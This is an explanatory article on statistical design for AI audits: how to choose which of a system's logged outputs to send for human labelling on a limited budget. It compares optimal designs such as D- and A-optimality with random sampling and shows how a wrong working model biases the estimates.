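# Choosing audit and evaluation items on a budget: optimal designs, random samples and wrong models

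## Choosing which items people should label

Item selection in an AI audit means deciding which of a system's outputs people will read and judge. An auditor who wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful advice may have a log of thousands of conversations but money for only a few hundred human judgements. The choice of conversations affects how precise the estimate is, and it can also introduce an error that paying for more judgements would not fix.

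An *item* is one thing a person can judge: a prompt with the system's response, a logged decision, or an attack from a red team (people who try to make a system misbehave). A *label* is a person's verdict on an item, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The *pool* is every item the auditor could send for labelling, and the *budget* is the maximum number of labels or total labelling cost. Before labelling starts, the auditor knows some features of every item, such as its topic or a score from another model. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a developer has updated a large language model (LLM) and must decide whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed within a tolerance. An LLM judge can assess every prompt cheaply but makes mistakes, and human labels are expensive.

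Labelling budgets are often small compared with the pool of items. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which combines LLM outputs with human annotation to fit regressions on text, uses 300 labelled comments from a corpus of 2,974 and 450 labelled events from 4,271. A third budget of 500 judgements covers only 100 of 3,575 sentences, because five people judged each sentence. Failures can also be rare. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) counts 1,535 harmful responses among 41,944 pairs of prompt and response, or 3.7%. Human verdicts also vary. In a check of that paper's labels, one annotator marked 161 pairs as harmful and another marked 103. Choosing items well doesn't resolve such disagreements, which require clearer instructions or several judges per item.

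Which items people should label depends on what the auditor wants to learn. Often that is the failure rate, the share of items on which the system fails, either in the pool or in a stated wider population. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the wider population.

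The auditor may instead want the coefficients of a *working model*, a regression model that links an item's known features to its label. These coefficients would show, for instance, how steeply failures rise with a risk score. Or the auditor may want to predict the labels of unlabelled items, perhaps to decide which responses need a second look.

The best items can differ between these aims. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), discusses how to choose a fixed number of test questions from a larger pool to measure a model's ability precisely. A question gives the most information about ability when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly, and almost none when the model gets it right 99% of the time. But easy items can still matter for estimating a failure rate, because if they make up most of the pool, their rare failures can account for a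 substantial share of all failures.

### A pool of 10,000 responses

Suppose an automatic classifier has given each of 10,000 logged responses a risk score x of 0, 1 or 2. The auditor can afford 300 human labels. The pool looks like this:

| Risk score x | Responses | Share of pool | True failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 30% | 2% | 60 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 200 |

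The pool holds 320 failures, so its failure rate is 3.2%. The auditor can see the scores and the number of responses at each score, but not the last two columns.

The working model is a straight line, with the failure rate equal to β₀ + β₁x. This model is wrong because the true rate rises by 1 percentage point between scores 0 and 1 but by 18 points between scores 1 and 2. Statisticians call a gap between a model's best fit and the true average response *misspecification*.

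With only three scores, the auditor could estimate a separate rate for each instead of fitting a line. But real pools may have dozens of features, and the auditor cannot afford labels for every combination of them. Having many features also makes misfit harder to spot. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, note that diagnosing it becomes nearly impossible once features outnumber labelled items.

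### Least squares and the information matrix

Least-squares linear regression picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between labels and fitted values. For the straight line, this sum is Σ(yᵢ − β₀ − β₁xᵢ)², where yᵢ is the label of item i and i runs over the labelled items.

Write f(x) for the column of features (1, x), where the 1 goes with the intercept β₀. The *information matrix* adds up the products of these features over the chosen items:

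M = Σ f(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)ᵀ

For a straight line and n labels, the top row of M is (n, Σxᵢ) and the bottom row is (Σxᵢ, Σxᵢ²). The least-squares estimate is

β̂ = M⁻¹ Σ f(xᵢ) yᵢ

so each coefficient is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the features. If the line is correct, and the labels carry independent noise with the same variance σ², the variance of the estimate follows directly:

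Var(β̂) = M⁻¹ (σ²M) M⁻¹ = σ²M⁻¹

A "larger" M therefore means more precise estimates of the coefficients. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) point out in *Optimal experimental design* that the information in a linear model does not depend on the unknown coefficients. The noise σ² also scales every choice of items alike, so an auditor can compare choices before buying any labels.

A *design* sets how many labels each kind of item gets. A proportional design for the 300 labels matches the pool's mix, with 180 labels at score 0, 90 at score 1 and 30 at score 2. Its M has rows (300, 150) and (150, 210), which gives the slope a variance of σ²/135 and the intercept a variance of about σ²/193. An equal design puts 100 labels at each score, and its M has rows (300, 300) and (300, 500). The slope's variance falls to σ²/200 because more labels are at the high end of the scale, but the intercept's variance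 rises to σ²/120.

Neither design is better for both coefficients. To rank them, the auditor has to reduce M to a single number, such as its determinant (for D-optimality) or the trace of its inverse (for A-optimality).

The variance σ² isn't constant either. A label that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 at score 0 and 0.16 at score 2. The variance is therefore about sixteen times as high for the riskiest responses as for the safest.

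### What more labels can and cannot repair

If we ran the same audit many times, the estimates would differ. Their *variance* measures how widely they spread around their own average, and their *bias* is the distance from that average to the truth. The mean squared error, the usual summary of how far off an estimate tends to be, is the variance plus the square of the bias.

More labels reduce the variance. A simple random sample of 300 responses from the example pool contains about 10 failures on average, and the failure rate estimated from it has a standard error (the square root of the variance) of about 1 percentage point. With 1,200 labels, the standard error falls to about half a percentage point.

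A larger sample may not reduce bias at all. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) documents two examples. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated first-dose COVID-19 vaccine uptake among US adults by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a week overestimated it by 14 points. Because the samples were so large, both surveys reported narrow confidence intervals around these wrong estimates.

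A wrong working model can cause bias even without the problem in those surveys, which was who answered. Berk, Buja and colleagues split each response into the best straight-line approximation, the *nonlinearity* (the gap between that line and the true average) and noise. Over the whole example pool, the best line gives failure rates of about −0.1% for score 0, 6.5% for score 1 and 13.2% for score 2. The true rates are 1.1 percentage points above the line, 4.5 below it and 6.8 above it, respectively.

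Those gaps average exactly zero when weighted by the pool's shares, because least squares with an intercept always makes the average misfit zero over the population on which the line was fitted. So a line that is wrong at every score can still give the right failure rate for the pool, provided the labelled items have the same mix of scores as the pool.

The best-fitting line depends on the mix of risk scores among the labeled items. Over the whole pool, its slope is 6.7 points per unit of risk score. With equal numbers of labels at each score, the estimated slope approaches 9.5 points as labels are added, and the estimated failure rate changes too. A budget ten times as large, with 1,000 labels at each score, would reduce the random variation around 9.5 but wouldn't move the estimate closer to 6.7. If the true rates lay on a straight line, both designs would estimate the same slope, and the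 choice between them would affect only the variance.

The usual variance formula, σ²M⁻¹, also omits a source of variation when the model is misspecified. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, show that when the line is wrong and the items are drawn at random, the fitted slope varies from draw to draw even if the labels contain no noise, because each draw has a slightly different mix of features.

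The textbook formula for standard errors, which assumes the model is correct, can err in either direction. Data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts show this when its results are compared with model-robust estimates, which do not make that assumption. For the percentage of industrial property, the textbook standard error was 0.32 and the robust one 0.59, a large enough difference to make an apparently clear association doubtful. For median income, the robust standard error was smaller, at 0.11 against 0.19.

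### Fixed choices and random draws

An auditor can choose items by a fixed rule, such as taking the responses that minimize the variance of the estimated slope, or pick them at random. In a probability sample, every item has a positive *inclusion probability*, which is its chance of being picked, and the auditor knows this probability for at least the items that are picked. For example, a simple random sample of 300 responses from 10,000 gives each response a 3% chance.

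With a random draw, each response's label is fixed but unknown until someone reads the response, and the only randomness is in which responses are drawn. With a fixed choice, there is no draw to average over, so any variance has to be calculated from a model of how the labels might have turned out. Brus, in *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, describes the first case as one population with many possible samples and the second as one sample with many possible populations.

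As a result, "unbiased" has two meanings, and confusing them can mislead an auditor. Brus simulated a map of values, took a sample that favoured high values, and predicted the whole map by kriging, a standard method of spatial interpolation. Kriging is unbiased on average over all the maps that its model could generate. On this map, however, its predictions were too high by 0.48 on average, compared with a model mean of 10. An auditor has only one pool, and a guarantee about the average over imaginary pools does not protect against a lopsided choice of items from it.

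Recent work on language models uses both methods. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which studies signs of psychological risk in LLM conversations, needed human labels to check an LLM judge. Because positive cases were rare and labelling was costly, the researchers targeted 644 responses by balancing classes and stratifying. The judge agreed with the human annotator 92.4% of the time, but the paper states that this figure describes the targeted sample, not the wider population. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), machines read all of the administrative texts and people review a random sample. Because each text's probability of selection is known, the human labels can correct the machine total with little or no bias, however skewed the machine readings are.

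A random draw can give some items a higher chance of selection than others. For example, the auditor can give score-2 responses a higher inclusion probability and correct for that when computing the rate. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses the A- and D-optimality criteria to set the probabilities of labelling. Random sampling differs from optimal design in that the items people see are drawn by chance, with known probabilities.

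### Where the three views part

Under *optimal design*, the auditor assumes the working model is correct and picks the items that make its estimates most precise. Under *probability sampling*, the auditor draws items with known inclusion probabilities, so the estimated failure rate does not depend on any model being right. Under *robust design*, the auditor keeps the working model but picks items that limit the worst error that a stated class of flaws in the model could cause.

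They disagree partly about how much damage a wrong model does. If the true failure rates deviate only slightly from the line, a design built for the line may gain more in precision than it loses in bias. In the example pool the deviation is severe, but the auditor can't know that at the outset. Robust design also requires someone to decide how large a departure from the model is worth guarding against.

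The purpose of the audit matters as much. Brus considers random sampling better for estimating the mean of a population, and a model better for mapping values across it, which in an audit corresponds to predicting unlabelled items. He describes a trade-off between validity and efficiency. Random sampling gives confidence intervals that can be trusted when samples are reasonably large, while a good model gives more precise estimates from the same number of observations.

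The sample does have to be reasonably large, however. Little (2022), in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, argues that inference based only on the random draw is unreliable in small samples, and that the standard interval for a proportion performs very poorly when the true proportion is near 0 or 1. An audit that finds ten failures in 300 labels is close to that second case. He adds that the usual estimators for random samples rest on implicit models and can do badly when those models are very unrealistic.

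The remaining disagreement is about evidence. Theory can identify the best design for a given amount of misfit, but only trials on actual language models can show how large the misfit tends to be and whether a designed set of items beats a random sample by enough to justify relying on the model used to choose it.

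## The case for optimal design: D- and A-optimality

Supporters of optimal design argue that when human labels are expensive, the auditor should label the items that add most to the precision of the working model. CAUSEweb's *Smith on Experimental Design* reproduces a passage by Kirstine Smith, a Danish statistician who worked under Karl Pearson in London. She wrote that when experiments take time or money, the question is how to choose observations so that "a limited number of them may give the maximum amount of knowledge".

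According to Atkinson's *Randomisation, Replication, Response Surfaces and Rosemary*, Smith's 1918 paper considered fitting polynomial curves up to the sixth degree over the range −1 to 1. She looked for the observation points that minimize the largest variance of any fitted value. A general theory took another four decades. In *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* (1959), Kiefer and Wolfowitz set out to compute where an experimenter should take observations and in what proportions.

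Jack Kiefer also presented the programme to the Royal Statistical Society in 1959. His paper discussed cases in which the classical balanced designs are not optimal and ways to verify that a design is optimal. Wynn's (1992) *Introduction to Kiefer (1959)* describes the occasion as a clash of statistical cultures. Atkinson quotes Kiefer's printed reply, in which Kiefer was disappointed that so many comments came from "a careless reading of my paper".

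Atkinson's account of two kinds of experiment helps explain the clash. In an agricultural trial, plots of land differ in complicated ways, so R. A. Fisher's tradition relied on replication, randomisation and grouping similar plots. In an industrial trial, each unit is another portion of the same chemicals, and the hard part is choosing settings such as temperature and reaction time. Optimal design suits the industrial case. An auditor who applies it to logged responses treats any two with the same features as interchangeable, although one may be a recipe and the other medical advice.

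### The criteria

An *approximate design*, written ξ, gives each kind of item a fractional weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one. Its information matrix is an average per label:

M(ξ) = Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)ᵀ

With n labels, the total information is nM(ξ) and the coefficients have variance σ²M(ξ)⁻¹/n. Fractional weights keep the mathematics simple, but they must later be converted to whole numbers of labels.

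The fitted model also predicts a failure rate for every item, labelled or not. The variance of the prediction at x is σ²/n times

v(x) = f(x)ᵀ M(ξ)⁻¹ f(x)

which is the *scaled prediction variance*. The common criteria are different ways of making M⁻¹ or v(x) small. In the table, c is a column of fixed numbers that picks out one combination of the coefficients.

| Criterion | Rule for choosing ξ | What the auditor gets |
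|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | maximise det M | the smallest joint confidence region for all the coefficients |
| A-optimality | minimise trace(M⁻¹) | the smallest sum of the coefficients' variances |
| V-optimality | minimise the average of v(x) over the pool | the most precise predictions on average |
| G-optimality | minimise the largest v(x) | the smallest variance for the worst-predicted item |
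| c-optimality | minimise cᵀM⁻¹c | the most precise estimate of one chosen quantity |

The joint confidence region in D-optimality is an ellipsoid around the estimated coefficients, and its volume is proportional to det(M)^(−1/2). Statisticians compare a design ξ with the best one, ξ*, using its *D-efficiency*, (det M(ξ)/det M(ξ*))^(1/d), where d is the number of coefficients. D-efficiency is also the ratio of the numbers of labels the two designs need for the same precision, so a design with an efficiency of 80% needs 100 labels to match the D-optimal design with 80.

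A-optimality is easier to explain to a client because it is based on the variance of each coefficient. But it ignores correlations between the estimates and adds variances that may have different units.

V- and G-optimality both concern predictions, but they can favour quite different designs. *Fast Computation of Highly G-optimal Exact Designs via Particle Swarm Optimization* (2022) describes a comparison in which designs with the smallest average variance (V-optimal, which the paper calls I-optimal) predicted more precisely than G-optimal designs over large parts of the region. The G-optimal designs did better only in the worst case. An auditor who will use predictions for the whole pool probably cares more about the average.

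With c-optimality, the auditor picks a single quantity to estimate. For a straight line, c = (0, 1) targets the slope, and c = (1, x̄), where x̄ is the pool's mean score, targets the line's prediction of the pool's failure rate. The best design can be as extreme as labeling only score-0 responses, if the target is the failure rate at score 0.

### The equivalence theorem

An auditor who has found a promising design cannot compare it with every other possible set of weights. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that this comparison is unnecessary. Provided at least one design has an invertible information matrix, these three statements about a design ξ are equivalent:

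1. ξ maximises det M, so it is D-optimal.
2. ξ minimises the largest value of v(x), so it is G-optimal.
3. The largest value of v(x) over all candidate items is exactly d, the number of coefficients.

The third statement is the most useful in practice, because the auditor can check it by computing v(x) once for each kind of item in the pool. If no value exceeds d, the design is D-optimal. If any value exceeds d, the design is not optimal, and the items with the highest values need more labels.

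The proof is short, and Sagnol (2014), in *Kiefer-Wolfowitz Equivalence Theorem, Duality*, sets it out clearly. It begins by averaging v(x) over the design's own items:

Σ wᵢ v(xᵢ) = trace(M⁻¹ Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)ᵀ) = trace(I) = d

This average is d for every design, good or bad, so the largest value of v(x) can never be below d.

Next, suppose the auditor moves a small share ε of the labels to a single kind of item x. The information matrix becomes (1 − ε)M + ε f(x)f(x)ᵀ, and the logarithm of its determinant starts to change at the rate

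v(x) − d

If v(x) is greater than d, the move increases the determinant, so the original design was not D-optimal. A D-optimal design therefore has v(x) ≤ d everywhere.

The converse also uses the fact that log det M is a concave function of M. If no small step from a point on a concave surface leads up, that point is the highest overall. So if no small transfer of labels improves the design, no larger change does either. Finally, the values of v(x) at the design's own items average d and none exceeds d, so each must equal d.

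All D-optimal designs for a given model have the same information matrix, even if their weights differ. If the model has d coefficients, no kind of item gets more than 1/d of the labels, and if the design uses exactly d kinds, each gets an equal share. Kiefer and Wolfowitz also show that, however large the pool, there is always a D-optimal design with at most d(d + 1)/2 + 1 kinds of item, which is 211 for a model with 20 coefficients.

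In practice the number can be far smaller. In Atkinson's example, with 20 candidate points, 20 observations and six coefficients, the best design uses eight of the points. He doubts that anyone could find a good design for that problem without an algorithm.

*Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) lists multiplicative and exchange methods among the algorithms that rely on the theorem. A simple multiplicative method repeatedly multiplies each weight wᵢ by v(xᵢ)/d. Items gain weight when v(x) is above d and lose it when v(x) is below d. The weights still add up to one because the weighted average of v(x) is d.

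Stopping early is fairly safe, because a design's D-efficiency is always at least d divided by the largest v(x). For example, if the model has two coefficients and v(x) peaks at 2.5, the design is at least 80% efficient.

Other criteria have their own versions of the check. For A-optimality, moving labels towards x reduces the trace of M⁻¹ whenever f(x)ᵀM⁻²f(x) is larger than that trace. *Efficient computational algorithms for approximate optimal designs* (2021) gives the resulting condition, which for a single item becomes

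f(x)ᵀ M⁻² f(x) ≤ trace(M⁻¹) for every x

*General Equivalence Theory for Optimum Designs (Approximate Theory)* (Kiefer, 1974) extends this approach to a broad family of criteria. It also covers observations that differ in variance and cost, which matters if a long conversation takes an annotator ten times as long as a short answer.

### The straight line worked through

Take the pool of 10,000 responses with risk scores 0, 1 and 2, and assume for now that the line is correct and every label has the same noise. For a straight line, det M equals the variance of the scores among the labelled items. That variance is largest when half the labels are at one end of the scale and half at the other. The D-optimal design therefore puts a weight of 0.5 on score 0 and 0.5 on score 2. Its information matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), which gives

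v(x) = 2 − 2x + x²

The values at scores 0, 1 and 2 are 2, 1 and 2. None exceeds two, the number of coefficients, so the design passes the check.

The A-optimal weights come from a similar calculation. When all the labels are at scores 0 and 2, the estimated intercept is just the average label at score 0, and the slope is half the difference between the two group averages. With n₀ labels at score 0 and n₂ at score 2, the variances are σ²/n₀ for the intercept and (σ²/4)(1/n₀ + 1/n₂) for the slope. Their sum is

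σ² (1.25/n₀ + 0.25/n₂)

The sum is smallest when the ratio of n₀ to n₂ is √1.25 to √0.25, or √5 to 1. That gives weights of 0.691 at score 0 and 0.309 at score 2. Low-risk responses get more labels because each one helps estimate both coefficients.

With these weights, trace(M⁻¹) is 2.618. The quantity f(x)ᵀM⁻²f(x) is 2.618 at scores 0 and 2, and 0.724 at score 1, so the A-optimality condition holds too.

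The next table compares these designs with the proportional and equal designs from the previous section, and adds the V-optimal design for this pool. All entries except the determinant are variances in units of σ²/n.

| Design | Labels at scores 0, 1, 2 | det M (D) | Sum of coefficient variances (A) | Largest prediction variance (G) | Average prediction variance (V) | Variance of the pool's rate (c) |
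|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.45 | 3.78 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal | a third each | 0.67 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 2.05 | 1.38 |
| D-optimal | 50%, 0%, 50% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| A-optimal | 69.1%, 0%, 30.9% | 0.85 | 2.62 | 3.24 | 1.54 | 1.02 |
| V-optimal | 66.3%, 0%, 33.7% | 0.89 | 2.63 | 2.96 | 1.54 | 1.03 |

Optimal design helps substantially with learning the coefficients. The proportional design has a D-efficiency of 67%, so it would need about 447 labels to match the D-optimal design with 300.

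The designs rank differently for estimating the pool's failure rate. The proportional design has the smallest variance of the five, and the D-optimal design needs 25% more labels to match it. If the line is correct, the variance of the predicted pool rate is 1 + (0.5 − m)²/s², in units of σ²/n, where m and s² are the mean and variance of the scores among the labelled items. Any design with a mean score of 0.5, the same as the pool's, reaches the minimum of 1, including one with 75% of labels at score 0 and 25% at score 2. D-optimality is therefore the wrong criterion for an auditor who wants the failure rate, even when the line is correct.

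An auditor may want to estimate both a slope and a failure rate well. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes two ways to handle both aims. A constrained design guarantees a minimum efficiency for one aim and then maximizes efficiency for the other. A compound design optimizes a weighted combination of the two. Under the usual conditions, varying the weight in the compound design gives the efficient constrained designs.

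In the example, the auditor could maximise det M while requiring the variance of the pool's rate to stay within 5% of its minimum. The resulting design puts about 64% of labels at score 0 and 36% at score 2, and its D-efficiency is still about 96%.

### Recoding the scores

The classifier's scores of 0, 1 and 2 are arbitrary labels for low, medium and high risk. The auditor could just as well have used −1, 0 and 1, or 0, 10 and 20. A straight line in one coding is also a straight line in the others and gives the same predictions.

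D-optimality doesn't depend on this choice. Recoding multiplies the feature column f(x) by a fixed invertible matrix A, which turns M into AMAᵀ and its determinant into det(A)² det M. Every design's determinant changes by the same factor, so the same design still has the largest one.

A-optimal weights do change:

| Coding of low, medium and high risk | A-optimal weights | D-optimal weights |
|---|---|---|
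| 0, 1, 2 | 0.691, 0, 0.309 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 0.952, 0, 0.048 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The coding 0, 10, 20 divides the slope by 10 and its variance by 100. The intercept's variance then dominates the sum, so A-optimality assigns almost all the labels to low-risk responses, even though the system and the pool have not changed. A-optimality is therefore a reasonable criterion only when the auditor has a reason to compare the coefficients in the units used. V-optimality avoids the problem because predictions are the same under every coding.

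All three codings leave the medium-risk responses without labels. In the D- and A-optimality conditions, the left-hand side is an upward-opening parabola in x, so it can reach its limit only at the two ends of the scale, and only items at the limit get any weight. *Equivalence theorems for compound design problems with application in mixed models* (2020) finds that the optimal designs also use only the end points when there are two groups of people whose lines vary from person to person.

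If the working model is correct, this is sensible, since a label in the middle gives less information about the slope. But the fitted line passes exactly through the average labels at scores 0 and 2, and the auditor has no observation that could reveal a bend between them or the bias it would cause. About 3,000 responses go unchecked.

Within the theory, the remedy is to add an x² term to the model for the suspected bend. The model then has three coefficients, and with three scores the D-optimal design puts a third of the labels at each score. This is the equal design in the table above. If the line is correct after all, the design is 82% D-efficient, so checking for curvature uses up the equivalent of 55 of the 300 labels. That loss is acceptable with one feature, but a model with 20 features has 210 possible squares and pairwise products, and the auditor cannot add them all.

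### Yes/no labels and locally optimal designs

The straight-line calculation assumed equal noise, but a yes/no label with failure probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is much higher at score 2 than at score 0. Suppose the auditor keeps the straight line but weights each label by the inverse of its variance, as efficient estimation requires. A label at x then contributes f(x)f(x)ᵀ/(p(1 − p)) to the information matrix. With the true rates of 1%, 2% and 20%, the D-optimal design puts half the labels at score 0 and half at score 1. High-risk responses get none because their labels are too noisy to be worth buying. This design is D-optimal under the model, but few auditors would accept a plan that ignores the group with 200 of the pool's 320 failures.

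The more usual model for yes/no labels is *logistic regression*, in which the log-odds of failure follow a line:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x

Here the contribution of a label is p(1 − p) f(x)f(x)ᵀ, so the variance multiplies the information instead of dividing it. This is because the coefficients act on the log-odds, and a small change in the log-odds changes the failure probability by p(1 − p) times as much. When p is near 0 or 1, even a large change in the coefficients barely affects the labels, so the labels provide little information about the coefficients.

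The auditor's problem is circular because the best items depend on p, which depends on β₀ and β₁, the coefficients the auditor is using the labels to estimate. A design that is optimal for one assumed set of coefficients is called *locally optimal*. In ordinary linear regression with constant noise, the best items don't depend on the coefficients.

If items are available at every level of risk, the locally D-optimal logistic design uses two levels with equal weight. Placing them at log-odds of −a and +a makes the determinant proportional to (p(1 − p))²a². Increasing a spreads the items out, which helps to estimate the slope, but makes each label less informative. The two effects balance when

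a(2p − 1) = 1, where p is the failure probability at +a

*D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (2022) finds numerically that a = 1.5434, which corresponds to failure probabilities of about 0.18 and 0.82. For another response curve, the paper finds that a symmetric pair at ±0.7680 fails the equivalence check, so it is not D-optimal.

An audit of a system that rarely fails may have no items with an 82% chance of failure. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) covers pools in which every item's risk is on the same side of 50%. In the logistic model, two kinds of item are still enough, and one of them can always be the kind with risk closest to 50%. When failures are rare, those are the riskiest items available.

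For a pool whose risks range continuously up to 20%, the D-optimal design puts half the labels on items with a 20% chance of failure and half on items with about a 2.9% chance. The example pool has only three risk levels. If the auditor knew the log-odds for each group and used them as the feature x, the D-optimal design would split the labels equally between the medium- and high-risk groups and skip the low-risk group.

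So for the same pool, D-optimality can leave out any of the three groups:

| Working model | Group with no labels |
|---|---|
| Straight line, constant noise | Medium risk |
| Straight line, noise p(1 − p) | High risk |
| Logistic, with log-odds as the feature | Low risk |

All three designs pass their own equivalence checks. The theorem shows whether a design is the best one for a given model, but it doesn't help in choosing the model.

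Item response theory, which psychometricians use to analyse tests, leads to the same circularity. In its two-parameter logistic model, a test-taker (here, an AI system) with ability θ answers question j correctly with log-odds aⱼ(θ − bⱼ), where bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ measures how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. The question gives information aⱼ²p(1 − p) about θ, where p is the probability of a correct answer. Among questions with the same aⱼ, the most informative has difficulty equal to θ, so choosing it requires knowing the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

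Estimating aⱼ and bⱼ is a separate design problem, in which we choose the test-takers. For a single question, the locally D-optimal design uses systems with about an 18% and an 82% chance of answering it correctly. Such systems are hard to find when every available system gets the question right.

### Designing without knowing the coefficients

Bad guesses at the coefficients can waste many labels. If the true log-odds of failure are 1.5 higher for every item than the auditor assumed, the odds are about 4.5 times as high, and the D-efficiency of the two-point logistic design at ±1.5434 falls to 72%. The estimates remain usable, but the auditor has in effect wasted more than a quarter of the labels.

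One remedy is to label a pilot sample, fit the model, and design the rest of the audit around the fitted coefficients. Rare failures make this less reliable. A pilot of 60 labels from the example pool, 20 at each score, has about a 55% chance of finding no failures in either the low- or the medium-risk group. The auditor would then know that both failure rates are probably low but could hardly tell them apart, and the best design depends on the difference between them.

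The auditor can also replace the single guess with a *prior*, a probability distribution over plausible coefficients, and maximise the average of log det M over it. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) states an equivalence theorem for such criteria, so the auditor can still certify that a design is optimal. The prior might come from an earlier version of the system or from an LLM judge's verdicts.

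How much the prior matters depends on the model. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) compares designs for a single feature x between 0 and 1. For a gamma model, used for positive measurements such as waiting times, the best design used the two ends of the range under every prior considered. For a Poisson model of counts, the best two-point design used x = 1/3 and x = 1 under six priors with the same average slope.

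The optimal design for the logistic model was less stable. The paper's reference coefficients were β₀ = 3 and β₁ = 3, which give probabilities between 95% and 99.8%, so one of the two outcomes is rare throughout, as in an audit of a mostly safe system. The locally optimal points were 0 and 0.675. Under all six priors, the point at 0, where the rare outcome is most common, stayed in the design. The other point moved, sometimes to different places for priors with the same average. Auditors with similar expectations but different degrees of confidence could therefore reasonably choose different items, though all their designs would include the riskiest ones.

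The auditor can also choose sequentially, labelling a few items, refitting the model and choosing again. Adding one label at x multiplies the determinant of the total information matrix by

1 + p(1 − p) f(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ f(x)

with M here the total for the labels so far and p the current estimate of the failure probability. The next item is the one for which this factor is largest. The method needs no good guess at the outset, but it does need annotators who can work in rounds. It can also repeat early mistakes, because a group that looks uninformative after a few labels may get no more.

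Atkinson describes a less rigid version for clinical trials. Patients arrive one at a time, and the trial selects each treatment with probability proportional to the prediction variance it would have for that patient, so the less certain treatment is more likely to be selected but not guaranteed. An audit could draw its next item the same way, which would give every group a chance of being selected and leave a record of each choice's probability.

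## Turning fractional weights into whole items

Optimal designs give each kind of item a fractional weight, but an auditor can only buy whole labels. This hardly matters in the example pool, where the A-optimal design puts 207.3 of the 300 labels at score 0 and 92.7 at score 2, which round to 207 and 93. Rounding is harder when the working model has so many features that almost every response is its own kind, because the auditor then has to decide whether to label each response.

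### Why whole numbers are harder

Finding the best fractional weights is a convex problem because any average of two fractional designs is another fractional design and log det M is concave. Any local optimum is therefore a global one, so a computer can find the best weights by improving them step by step.

The average of two whole-number designs may not be a whole-number design. If one includes a response and the other leaves it out, the average includes half of that response. An auditor choosing 300 of 10,000 distinct responses has more than 10⁵⁸³ possible sets, and even when no single swap improves a set, a better one may exist.

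Singh and Xie (2018), in *Approximation Algorithms for D-optimal Design*, note that finding the best whole-number design under D-optimality is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Nikolov, Singh and Tantipongpipat (2018), in *Proportional Volume Sampling and Approximation Algorithms for A-Optimal Design*, proved that when there are only as many labels as coefficients, even getting within a certain constant factor of the best design under A-optimality is NP-hard. These results concern the worst cases, and good approximations are possible with larger budgets.

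The auditor can also use the fractional optimum to judge a whole-number design. A design with nᵢ labels for each kind of item has weights nᵢ/n, so it is one of the candidates in the fractional problem and cannot be better than the optimum. If a set of items is 97% as efficient as the fractional optimum, no other set of the same size can be more than about 3% more efficient. Yeh and Zhou (2024), in *CVXSADes*, suggest 95% as a practical threshold for a highly efficient design.

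### Efficient rounding

Suppose a design gives four kinds of item a weight of 0.25 each, and the auditor has a budget of six labels. Each kind's share is 1.5 labels. Ordinary rounding turns every 1.5 into 2, which makes eight labels, two over budget.

Such mismatches are common. Pukelsheim and Rieder (1992), in *Efficient rounding of approximate designs*, considered 20 published A-optimal designs with weights rounded to three decimal places. The rounded weights added up to one in only half of them. Their alternative, *efficient rounding*, divides n labels among the ℓ kinds of item that have positive weight:

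1. Multiply each weight wᵢ by n − ℓ/2 and round every result up to get nᵢ.
2. If the total is below n, add a label to the kind with the smallest nᵢ/wᵢ, and repeat until the total is right.
3. If the total is above n, remove a label from the kind with the largest (nᵢ − 1)/wᵢ, and repeat.

In the example, n − ℓ/2 is 4, so each kind starts with one label. Two labels remain and all four ratios are equal, so the auditor can give one each to any two kinds. If the working model has four coefficients, the resulting design has a D-efficiency of 94%, and no other division of six labels among these kinds does better.

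Yeh and Zhou give a less tidy case, with weights of 0.2493, 0.2465, 0.1033, 0.1517 and 0.2492 and a budget of ten. The multiplier is 7.5, and rounding up gives 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2 labels, or nine in total. The tenth label goes to the first kind, whose weight is only 0.0001 higher than the fifth's.

The method works because it limits how far any kind can fall below its intended share. Let r be the smallest value of nᵢ/(nwᵢ), the ratio of a kind's actual share to its weight. Every term in the rounded design's information matrix is then at least r times the corresponding term in the original, so

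M(rounded) ⪰ r M(ξ)

where ⪰ means that the left side has at least as much information about every combination of coefficients. The rounded design is therefore at least r times as efficient under D-optimality, A-optimality and any other criterion that increases with information and scales in proportion to it. Efficient rounding makes r as large as possible. In the ten-label case r is 0.80, so the efficiency is at least 80%.

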